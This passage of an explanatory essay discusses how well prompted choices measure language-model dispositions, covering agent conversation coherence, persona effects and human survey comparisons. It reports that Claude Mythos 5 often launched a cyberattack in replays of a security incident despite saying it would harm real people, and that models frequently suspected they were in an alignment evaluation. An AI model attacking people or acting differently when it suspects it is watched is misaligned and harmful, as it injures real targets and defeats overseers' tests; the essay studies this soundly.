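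Conversation is a more open-ended test. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, surveyed simulated Americans about topics that ranged from taxes to Coca-Cola and Pepsi, and about how easily others change their minds. They then paired the agents for a discussion, and another model scored how far they agreed, from 1 to 5. The agents ran on nine small open models. The researchers used theories of human behaviour to predict what people with the same survey answers would do:

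| Prediction | Result for Gemma 3 12B | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with similar views agree more | Agreement falls from 3.76 to 1.90 as views diverge | 5 of 9 |
| More open pairs agree more | They do | 7 of 9 |
| Instructions to take a firm stance make opposed agents agree less | They agree more, by 0.20 | 1 of 9 |
| Pairs with a shared dislike agree as much as pairs with a shared liking | 2.6 for dislike, 4.8 for liking | 0 of 9 |
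| The topic makes no difference when views are identical | It shifts agreement by up to 0.71 | 0 of 9 |
| Among opposed pairs, the least open agree least | They agree most | 1 of 9 |

Most of the models passed the two broad tests, but almost none passed the four detailed ones. A researcher who checked only whether similar agents agree more would have missed these failures.

Some of the detailed predictions may be too strict. Two people who both dislike a tax can still argue about why, and Mooney and colleagues didn't check the predictions against human conversations. The scoring model may also have mistaken shared criticism of a topic for disagreement. Neither problem easily explains why opposed agents agreed more after being told to stand firm. The researchers note that models tend to be overly agreeable, which could outweigh the agents' survey answers.

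Both studies measure only text about imaginary money or opinions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied a model that could take actions, using replays of a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Their *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 often launched a cyberattack even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

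### Models that suspect a test

A model might also choose differently when it suspects the situation isn't real. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended).

When a model raises the possibility of a test in 96% of runs, its choice share contains almost no information about what it does when it suspects nothing. Suppose it picks A in 700 of 1,000 runs and mentions a possible test in 960 of the 1,000. With the same total, it could have picked A in all of the other 40 runs or in none of them, and its share in the 960 would be 69% or 73% respectively. A researcher could look at the 40 runs separately, but they might differ from the rest in other ways, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning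 it.

A model can suspect that it is in a simulation without acting on that suspicion. In the replays of the security incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, which suggests that its belief in a simulation wasn't the main cause of the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their improvement is harder to interpret.

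Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because a model that suspects a test may behave well for that reason.

The 96% comes from an alignment evaluation, not from short dilemmas with two options. A question about a fictional baker is openly hypothetical, so there is no pretense for a model to detect. But the model may give the answer it expects an evaluator to approve of, as people sometimes do in surveys. A researcher could test for this by putting the same offer in an ordinary-looking inbox and comparing how often the model chooses each option.

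### The character's disposition or the model's

If the model sells the bakery while playing Ines, the 70% could describe Ines, the model or some combination of the two. Mazeika and colleagues had models play well-known American politicians, with prompts such as "You are Joe Biden", and choose between outcomes. The values for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. Values measured under one persona are therefore poor evidence of the same model's values under another.

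Researchers would have to check the answers against the politicians themselves to learn whether they show the politicians' own dispositions. Ines has only the tendencies her description supports, and readers may disagree about what those are.

The runs can show how this model plays someone with Ines's description. That is a disposition of the model, but it is conditional on the description. It can still matter in practice. If a company gives its assistant a persona, its customers deal with the model's behaviour under that persona and may never see its default behaviour.

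A researcher can test how much of the 70% comes from Ines by removing her, replacing her with other characters and having other models play her. If several models keep the bakery by default but sell it when playing Ines, her description probably led them to sell, although the models may also share a stereotype about women who gave up a degree. The comparison is often inconclusive because a model makes the same choice with or without the character, as usually happened in the story replays by Zhang and colleagues.

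### Human survey answers

People's survey answers don't meet some of these premises either. A poll of 1,000 people usually uses only one wording of each question. If the pollster wants to know what people think about the subject regardless of how the question is worded, the design effect is a problem for the poll too.

People answered more consistently than models in at least one direct comparison, in which Cheung and colleagues reversed everyday moral questions. But Park and colleagues found that people also contradict themselves when asked the same questions again two weeks later.

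People's answers can also be a poor guide to what they would do. Nobody can check what people would do with YouGov's button, for example. But pollsters can compare how people say they will vote with the election result, and so learn when stated intentions are reliable.

The percentage of people who choose an option is a count of people, most of whom would probably give the same answer again, even when it is a poor guide to how they behave. If one model chooses an option 70% of the time on one prompt, that figure only describes how often its randomly sampled answers pick that option.

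Sampling, stability and coherence are much easier to test in models than in people, because a model can answer 1,000 versions of the bakery question in separate runs with no memory of the others. A person who answers ten versions will notice the repetition and try to be consistent. Conduct is harder to test than the other three, in both people and models. To test it in the bakery case, a researcher would have to let the model manage an inbox, send it the hotel group's offer many times in different words, and count how often it accepts.
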